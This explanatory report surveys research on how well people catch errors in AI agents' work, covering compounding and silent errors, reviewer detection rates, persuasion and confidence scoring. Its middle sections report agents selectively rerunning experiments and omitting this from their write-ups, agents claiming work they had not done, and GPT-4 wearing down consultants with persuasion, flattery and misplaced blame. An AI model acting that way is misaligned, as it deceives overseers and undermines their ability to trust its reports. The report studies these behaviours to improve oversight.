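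METR bases its human task times on people with little or no background on the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelance contractors. An agent that matches them on a three-day task has matched someone who doesn't know the client. METR's tasks also come with full instructions and clear criteria for success, while professional work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

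Agents do less well when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an index in which evaluators compare an agent's whole deliverable with a paid professional's on real freelance projects. Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of the projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. An agent can fail such tests for many reasons, so the results don't show how much of the shortfall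 comes from not knowing the situation.

One reason long tasks go wrong is that they have more steps. Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with a probability *p* of being right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, then

chance that every step is right = *pⁿ*.

For 50 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

| Number of steps | Each step 99% reliable | Each step 99.9% reliable |
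|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |

Errors in real work are rarely independent. If the agent starts by assuming that "pumps" includes household pumps, every later step that uses the size of the market will also be wrong. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a 50-step task contains half an error on average, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, 39% of attempts contain at least one error. Clustering lowers that share but raises the average number of errors in the attempts that have any.

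METR's results suggest that failures depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which is how long a task takes a person when the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result all six times. A team that checks an agent's work by running the same agent again may therefore just repeat the failure.

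The calculation also assumes that errors stay in the work, but agents correct many of their own. If an agent finds and repairs 80% of its errors, the failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of getting all 50 steps right rises from 61% to about 90%. Self-correction works best when an error produces a sign the agent can detect, such as a program that crashes or a balance sheet that doesn't balance. Software gives many such signs, which probably helps explain the long time horizons on METR's tasks.

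A silent error gives no visible sign, so someone has to look for it to find it. For example, an agent can enter the duty on complete pumps in a spreadsheet about parts without triggering an error message. If 10 of the 50 steps can fail silently, each with a 99% chance of being correct, and the agent repairs every error in the other 40, the chance of a fully correct result is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Getting better at repairing crashes won't raise that chance.

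Telling an agent to review its own work doesn't reliably find such errors. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues restarted each agent for up to five rounds to reassess and improve its paper, stopping when the agent judged the paper complete. Of the 135 finished papers, 114 still failed an integrity check, which tested whether the paper matched the work behind it. The agents' records showed recurring weaknesses, including checking their own work leniently, being reluctant to redo earlier steps, and narrowing the task without saying so. The study had no comparison group without the extra rounds, so the rounds may have helped somewhat.

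Early assumptions also become hard to see in long tasks. Suppose the agent converts local prices at last year's exchange rate in step 4. By step 40 the conversion is part of a profit forecast, and the reader sees only the profit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs and intermediate files behind it. Readers can ask the agent where the figure came from, as a client can ask a human analyst, but they then have to check the agent's explanation too.

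### The agent's report on its own work

An agent usually ends a long task with a summary of what it did, such as "I checked all figures against official sources". This summary is also an unverified claim, but it is tempting to accept because it appears to show that all the other claims have been checked.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found misleading write-ups when they tested whether agents could do original research at Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new method for training language models and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They then compared the results with a method published by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

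The agents' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which produce slightly different scores by chance, and reported the better scores. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left its own out. Both also presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye comment that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but omitted that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

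Suppose an agent preparing a sales forecast tries 20 worthless formulas on past sales, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to work by luck. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the agent reports only that formula, a reviewer who recalculates its accuracy will get the same figure as the agent. The reviewer can find the problem only by seeing the record of the other 19 attempts, and has to know enough about forecasting to ask for it.

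The scientific papers in *Into the Unknown* had more direct faults. They failed the integrity check most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. Newer models did better. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none.

A paper failed the check if it missed any one condition, and the judge was an AI model, GPT-6 Astra. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many but ranked the agents' developers in the same order. The failure rate therefore depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also found that papers almost never failed the conditions meant to catch outright cheating, such as typing a desired result into the code. Most failures were mismatches between the paper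 and the work, which someone reading only the paper couldn't have seen.

### Twenty professionals and a circular model

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals use an agent on an analysis with a serious flaw that was easy to miss. The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers from one large technology company. They had 30 minutes and used GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had used the same task to assess data-science applicants, who had several days and no AI.

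The task was to use data about how people work to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. Participants therefore had to construct a substitute for the missing label, which is the outcome a model learns to predict.

Without guidance, the agent created the label from the same data it then used to predict that label. For instance, it might label people as leavers if they attend few meetings and work late, then train a model to predict leavers from their meetings and working hours. The model only has to reproduce the rule that created the label, so it scores about 90% or more. That accuracy is meaningless because the label isn't based on who actually left. A consultant would make the same mistake by defining likely pump buyers as large farms with a well, then claiming that farm size and wells predict who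 will buy a pump.

Fifteen participants submitted a notebook, a document that combines code and results, containing a trained model. Eleven of the models were circular, and none of the people who submitted them noticed. Four of those 11 people were experts by Ma and colleagues' measure, which used participants' ratings of their own data-science experience and confidence, not their job titles. Only two of the 20 participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were experienced with data and worked as data scientists. An AI grading aid also sometimes missed the circularity. The researchers corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly for the validity of the model.

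After the task, Ma and colleagues asked participants what their model predicted, what information it used and whether it had this flaw. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%, but expertise helped only those who used it during the task. Three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those who understood little had handed the work to three subordinate agents and run out of time before reading the result.

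The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven whom the researchers could score. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero for understanding, while one data scientist understood everything and completed 12.5%. The half-hour limit must account for some of this, since examining the data left less time to produce output. With several days, a careful analyst might manage both. But under a tight deadline, a manager who judges staff by how much they deliver would prefer the two designers.

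Before the task began, Ma and colleagues also measured participants' trust in AI and their comfort delegating to it. Trust had a rank correlation of 0.68 with confidence in the finished output and 0.53 with satisfaction (1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship). It had no significant correlation with how complete or valid the notebook was. Everyone used the same agent, so differences in trust reflected the people and not the agent's reliability. A reviewer's confidence in a document is therefore weak evidence that the document is sound.

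Participants' accounts of their own involvement were unreliable too. Seven of the 12 novices let the agent decide more than they had said they would, and none let it decide less. The question was about their usual work, which may explain part of the difference. Observed involvement was a better guide to understanding, with a correlation of 0.73.

The study had only twenty participants, all from one company and doing one task with one agent, so it can't establish how common these patterns are. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies. The study also tested knowledge of data science, so its findings apply more directly to judging a method than to knowing a client.

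Close reading didn't make up for missing knowledge. Two designers read the agent's output carefully, one of them almost line by line, and both ended with a validity score of 38%. One kept reading after saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues." Others asked the agents to do the checking. One participant had agents criticise each other's work, and another asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both participants ended up with complete notebooks, but their models were circular.

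Participants also reviewed a flawed notebook without AI. More than half of them usually objected when the text stated something wrong, and 70% caught a decision to exclude people who hadn't adopted the software under study. None of the 20 participants caught an error that required comparing the text with the results. The notebook reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically no relationship, but the text explained what a negative relationship would mean.

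## How well do professionals catch an agent's errors?

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, a task close to ordinary business review. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533", and judged whether the statement was right. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the wrong ones on errors that language models make with such tables.

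Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the number was garbled, for example by a confused digit, and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules about which emissions to count, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Weak knowledge of the rules also led people to reject correct work. Only 21% of participants recognized that a figure for the technology company BlackBerry was correct, which required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

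In the pump report, a price with two swapped digits resembles the first kind of error, a price from the wrong year resembles the second, and applying the duty on complete pumps to a company that ships parts resembles the third. Each percentage comes from very few tables. The participants were online workers, and an analyst trained in emissions accounting would probably do better on the rules.

Beck and colleagues had surveyed some of the participants about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable attitudes missed fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The result was the opposite in a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, where people who scored high on complacency detected more failures. Whether scepticism helps may therefore depend on the task.

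The size of an error also affects whether experts catch it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer of the pump report would find four or five of the ten wrong claims and query 19 correct ones. The experts also rarely revised their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI's, so noticing a problem did not always lead them to act on it.

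### Lawyers and accountants

Little research measures how many errors lawyers or accountants catch in an AI's work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a survey of research on legal AI, found that the literature is small, slow-growing, and varied in what it measures. Some studies count hallucinations in general-purpose models or errors in commercial research tools, one measures whether law professors prefer AI answers to human ones, and another tests whether AI models can verify citations.

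Court records show that lawyers sometimes fail to catch fabricated citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 filings that contained them, and the number is growing each year. This count doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many fabricated citations lawyers removed before filing, and some filers were representing themselves. But an invented case is among the easiest errors to find, so many of these filers probably didn't check their citations.

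Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) thought subtler errors were harder to detect and potentially risky. One described legal research tools that produce reasonable-sounding text and cite real cases that don't support it. For example, a tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity might describe the conditions under which a court accepts the defence and cite a case that doesn't contain them.

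BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* summarises a randomised trial with law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool that draws on legal sources, made about as many factual errors as those who worked without AI. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before answering, produced more hallucinations than Vincent AI. These results depend on both how many errors the tool made and how many the students removed, so they don't show how well the students checked.

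In accounting, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes how auditors reviewed workpapers, the documents that record an audit's evidence and conclusions, after agents had completed them. The auditors found four recurring faults:

- Agents changed one part of a workpaper without following the effects through. One agent added figures to a table, and the column total then included amounts that didn't belong in it.
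- They stopped searching too early. One agent read a schedule of shipping deadlines, didn't find the details it needed and concluded that they were unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them.
- They judged the quality of evidence poorly.
- They were reluctant to leave an item open when the evidence didn't settle it.

Unlike most reviewers, the auditors could compare each workpaper with one that other auditors had completed. They also repeated some of the procedures. Their findings show what an agent gets wrong in an audit, but a reviewer without a completed workpaper for comparison would have to notice the same errors unaided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which proposes a procedure for accountants working with AI, doesn't assume that laboratory findings about overreliance apply to accountants.

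### Silent errors in an agent's code

Programming offers more detailed evidence of how a check fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks, with an agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was right in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible error, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error and passed the check. The code had to pass before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned them that the check covered only basic functions.

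Of the 71 silent-error tasks with usable results, participants fixed the error in 28, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's total charges but ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

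| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Participant did more than run the required check | 65 |
| Participant examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The examination produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Participant understood the evidence | 30 |
| Participant fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two errors without a targeted test. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, but in 23 tasks they ran only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code. In five other tasks, participants produced output that exposed the error but didn't recognise it.

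Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more errors. The successful attempts also included longer stretches without typing, which may reflect reading and thinking. Gaze and heart rate didn't reliably separate successes from failures.

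The share of silent errors that participants fixed rose with their skill in Python, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the finding of Ma and colleagues that reviewers need to understand the work itself, and they suggest that regular use of agents does not replace that understanding.

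After participants saw their results on the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised more of the errors. Practice may account for some of the gain, since nobody repeated the tasks without seeing their results.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between. In interviews with 12 other people before the experiment, one described a similar lapse: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

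The 9% comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the pattern suggestive. It also doesn't quite fit their explanation that a visible failure raises alertness and the effect then fades. Participants who hadn't yet met a visible failure in that round fixed 39% of silent errors, so fading alertness should only bring the rate back to about 39%. Chance is an obvious possible cause of the further drop to 9%, given so few people. Differences between the tasks are another, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

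These rates don't transfer directly to business. The participants were aged 19 to 35, with an average age of 25, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. They worked for minutes on code that nobody would use, and one said the low stakes gave little reason for effort. A consultant who knows the client and will have to answer for mistakes has more reason to check and more knowledge to draw on. Detection also varied by task, from 8% on one to 75% on another.

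Other differences suggest that business reviewers could do worse. The agent's first version was wrong in four of every six tasks, so participants saw errors far more often than a team whose agent is right 95% of the time. If attention does fade after correct work, it has much longer to fade in a 200-claim report. Participants could also run the code to see what it did, but most claims in a market-entry report can't be tested that way. The finding most likely to carry over is that people do check, but in ways that couldn't reveal the error. For example, a consultant might confirm that every figure has a citation, which wouldn't reveal that a market had been counted twice.

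### Confidence in one's own checks

Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have missed an error. Participants in the coding experiment missed a silent error in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those (79%) they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Between rounds, they learned that some of their earlier solutions were wrong, but this didn't make their confidence a better indicator.

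Dissanayake and colleagues also asked participants how thoroughly they had checked, which was a better indication of whether they had caught an error than how sure they were. The average rating was 4.14 for silent errors that they caught and 3.49 for those that they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was less useful because some people give higher ratings than others. A manager could therefore learn much more from a reviewer who says they checked a report less thoroughly than usual than from one who is sure that it is right.

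In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found the same mismatch among 86 programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a program's result must meet. Each participant saw ten short programs, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertions were correct. One program listed the items that two lists shared. The wrong assertion for it sounded plausible but rejected correct results whenever a shared item appeared more than once in the first list.

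The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would get by guessing between two answers. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. Interviews with ten other programmers suggest one reason. They often compared each part of an assertion with the written description of the program, and a wrong assertion can match that description phrase by phrase. Reviewers run the same risk when they check a report by confirming that it covers every topic in the client's brief.

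In the study by Ma and colleagues, participants who trusted AI more were also more confident in their finished work, but the work wasn't measurably better. Results were therefore similar across three different tasks, but all three involved programming or data analysis. Lawyers or accountants might judge their own checks better, since they are trained to document evidence.

### Questioning the agent

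A reviewer who doubts a claim can ask the agent to defend it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study in which 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The employees were analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to choose one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

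When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added more statistics in its favour. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. If they still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply, it blamed the consultant for a gap in the analysis, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data." The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, argues that people may accept the output because the model has persuaded them or worn them down.

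Walsh reports how the model argued, but not how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation as a result. The size of the study is also unclear. In *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, Stackpole (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, and the 72 may be the ones who challenged the model.

The education writer Downes (2026) objects that the model was old and that the task may have had no correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's judgement, and nobody would call that manipulation. The objection is a good one, because keeping to one brand isn't an error if several were reasonable choices. The researchers also counted setting out calculations and giving structured reasons as persuasion, but a good analyst does both when a client asks for a justification. The apologies that changed nothing and the misplaced blame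 are better evidence of a fault.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond to disagreement. About 96% of the models' first answers were correct, so a model that held its position was usually right to do so. Even then, the same reply can be responsible or evasive, depending on the stakes and the user's reasons for objecting.

More recent models still repeat some wrong answers after seeing contradictory evidence. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) describes tests in which models answered questions about videos as clues arrived one by one. When a new clue contradicted a model's previous answer, the four leading commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, repeated the answer 15–29% of the time and switched to one that fitted all the clues 39–62% of the time. The 14 open models repeated the contradicted answer 29–65% of the time. Nobody in these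 tests was trying to win an argument, so flattery and rhetoric do not explain the repeated answers.

Models can also change their answers too easily when users disagree. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) call rejecting a valid correction stubbornness and accepting a false one gullibility. They tested GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and health. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 27% after three rounds of arguments for a wrong answer. When the arguments were for the right answer, it corrected 85% of its initial mistakes after three rounds.

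GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have behaved so differently because they were challenged in different ways. The consultants mostly asked the model to clarify or justify an open-ended recommendation, which encourages it to defend that recommendation. Tan and colleagues instead told the model that a specific different answer was correct. A model may therefore defend its figure when a reviewer asks "Are you sure the duty is 5%?" but change it when the reviewer writes "The duty is 12%", and neither response establishes the correct duty.

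*Room to Reconsider* (2026) gives a rule for when challenging a model makes its answers more accurate. Let *a* be the share of its first answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects when challenged, and *k* the share of right answers that it abandons. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

Challenging a model's answers improves its accuracy only if *a*, the share of its first answers that are right, is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers it corrects when challenged and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. An accurate model has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the break-even point on one science test was 93.2%, and 85.9% of its first answers were right, so challenges helped. For OLMo-2 7B, another small model, the break-even point was 74.2%, and 76.6% of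 its first answers were right. Challenges probably lowered its accuracy slightly, though the estimated loss of 1.2 points is within the margin of error. Both models also abandoned more than a tenth of the right answers they had given with at least 90% confidence.

Applying the rule to the pump report shows why a team shouldn't challenge every claim and accept whatever comes back. Suppose the agent corrects 60% of its wrong claims when challenged and abandons 10% of its right ones (both figures are invented). It then corrects six of the ten wrong claims but abandons 19 of the 190 right ones, which leaves the report with 177 right claims instead of 190. The first answer was right in 19 of the 25 cases where the agent changed it. A changed answer is a good reason to look the claim up, because a claim that changes is more likely than average to have been wrong at first, but the change doesn't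 show which version is true.

### Explanations, warmth and personal context

An agent's explanation can make its answer more convincing without helping the reader judge whether the answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and some also saw explanations in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

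Marusich and colleagues found that people followed an AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. People's accuracy didn't change significantly, apparently because the explanations also led them to follow more wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing, and also slowed people's decisions. The separate analysis of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so its result needs confirmation.

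The experiment with assertions supports the same conclusion. Kaufman and Murali showed each programmer some assertions with an AI-written comment describing them in plain English and others without one. The comments had no overall benefit. Programmers made worse judgements when the comments were inaccurate than when they were accurate, and inaccurate comments made them more confident than having no comment (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). A reader who uses an agent's explanation to check its claim can therefore become more confident in a wrong judgement.

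Developers can also adjust an assistant's manner. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested the effects of warmth and personal context on 407 people, using an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4. Participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then talked to the assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, before deciding again. The warm version used praise and emojis, and the personalised version related its arguments to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

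The plain assistant shifted people's confidence away from the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal context reduced that shift by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. The differences between versions had no detectable effect on people's decisions. In every version, 54–60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval.

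The scenario had no right answer, so these switches show that the assistant influenced participants, not that it led them into error. The assistant also had the last word, and no comparison group read the same arguments from a human or simply reconsidered after a pause, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the source being an AI. But it suggests that a polite, neutral tone doesn't protect people from being swayed. A consultant who is wary of a gushing chatbot could be less wary of a plain one that is just as wrong. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were also more likely to follow the assistant, although they trusted its competence less, which is another case where greater reliance didn't reflect greater trust.

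### Trust during a working session

Most of these experiments measure trust or confidence once, or once for each task. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a system that estimates trust after every exchange with a chatbot and compares it with an estimate of how trustworthy the chatbot is. Fifteen people tried it on tasks in hiring, finance or law, five in each field, for a total of 144 recorded steps. Observers secretly introduced flaws into some of the chatbot's answers. The system calculates

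trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness,

with both estimates between 0 and 1. If the gap is larger than a set threshold, the system records over-trust, and if it is equally far below zero, under-trust.

The system recorded over-trust on 55 steps, under-trust on 48 and good calibration on 41, but these counts depend heavily on the researchers' choices. After a pilot, they set the threshold at 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring, so a gap of 0.07 would count as over-trust in the legal tasks and as good calibration in the hiring tasks. They also started the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, its underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, so every participant began in under-trust. After that, the trustworthiness estimate changed only when an observer judged an answer better or worse, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the answers.

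The results after the hidden flaws depend less on the thresholds. Observers made the chatbot's answers worse 25 times, and in 16 cases the estimate of the participant's trust didn't change. The pattern was the same for people with and without a background in the field. About 85% of the estimate comes from whether the participant accepted or rejected the answer, and the rest from ratings. It therefore mostly measures reliance, and an unchanged estimate usually means that the person behaved as before. Some may have noticed a flaw and judged it too small to matter. Several participants tolerated incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but not errors in calculations or legal terms.

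When a standard warning to verify the output carefully appeared alone, the trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps. When an answer was openly corrected, the estimate rose in five of nine cases and fell in three. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can lower trust when it reveals a flaw the person hadn't noticed.

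## Can a model's confidence show reviewers where to look?

Ana can't look up all 200 claims in the pump report before the deadline. If the agent gave each claim a confidence score, and wrong claims tended to score lower than right ones, she could start with the lowest scores.

### Two ways to judge a score

Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort claims into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its claims that are right. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

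calibration error = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share right − average confidence|.

Discrimination is how well a score separates right claims from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

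Here are three invented sets of scores for the pump report. The last column assumes that Ana recognises every error she looks at.

| Confidence scores | Calibration error | AUC | Errors found by checking the 40 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 2 on average |
| 80% for 40 claims (8 wrong), 98.75% for the other 160 (2 wrong) | 0 | 0.82 | 8 |
| 70% for every right claim, 60% for every wrong one | 0.315 | 1 | 10 |

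The first row repeats the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated but useless score. The third set is badly calibrated but would lead Ana straight to all ten errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that statisticians had separated these two properties by 1983.

The AUC also gives a rough idea of Ana's workload. On average, (1 − AUC) × 190 right claims score below each wrong claim. With an AUC of 0.79, that is about 40 claims, compared with 95 if the scores were random. Errors are rare in this report, so even a fairly good score puts many right claims ahead of them in the queue.

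### Four sources of confidence scores

**Token probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence score is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several kinds of score on 23 open models in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.11.

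A report has no multiple-choice answers to score, so the usual confidence score is an average over the tokens in a passage. In a smaller test on open questions, Terranova and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.54 for this average. The average partly measures how predictable the wording is. A model that is certain of a 5% duty might write "the duty is 5%" or "importers pay 5%", so each phrasing gets only part of the probability. Many commercial models also don't show users token probabilities.

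Anyone can ask an agent to state its confidence in each claim as a percentage. In the tests by Terranova and colleagues, these percentages were the worst calibrated of all the scores, and the models tended to give multiples of five. *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, a 2026 paper on how models communicate risk, describes an earlier study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

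In a variant called P(True), the model is given a question and its own answer, then asked whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the token "True". This method avoids round percentages but requires access to token probabilities.

**Sampling several answers.** A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. They ask the model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, placing two answers together if each implies the other. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

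semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p* × ln *p*.

Suppose Ana asks for the import duty ten times. If every answer is 5%, the entropy is 0. If seven answers are 5% and three are 12%, it is 0.61. If all ten answers differ, it is 2.30. Higher entropy means lower confidence. Grouping answers by meaning keeps different phrasings of the same answer from counting as disagreement, but the groups can be too fine. In one example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as a disagreement.

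Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a score based on token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues split longer texts into claims, generate questions that each claim would answer, and sample three new answers to each question. Even with one question per claim, the pump report would need 600 extra answers.

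**A separately trained calibrator.** The fourth source is a second, usually much smaller, program that learns from examples to predict whether an answer is right. One common type, a probe, takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The developer needs access to those activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a probe did worse when the questions it was tested on differed from those it was trained on.

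### Errors that the model repeats

Sampling detects errors that change from one attempt to the next, but an agent may wrongly give the 5% duty on complete pumps every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the wrong first answer. They tested four models on two sets of factual questions and compared how well each detection method distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUCs.

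| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because an error the model repeats every time has almost no entropy. Its AUC can fall below 0.5, since right answers sometimes vary and then look less certain than the repeated errors. Every other method also did worse, including probes with access to the model's activations, and this result is more informative than the failure of semantic entropy.

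Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of errors repeated across samples stayed about the same or rose slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated errors will make up a growing share of the errors reviewers have to find, and agreement between samples will become a weaker sign of accuracy. The models in this study date from 2024, so whether newer models follow the pattern remains to be tested.

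A second model helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. The benefit could be smaller for situational errors. If neither model has information about the manufacturer's plan to ship parts, both may apply the duty on complete pumps with high confidence.

### Comparing each token with a stronger model

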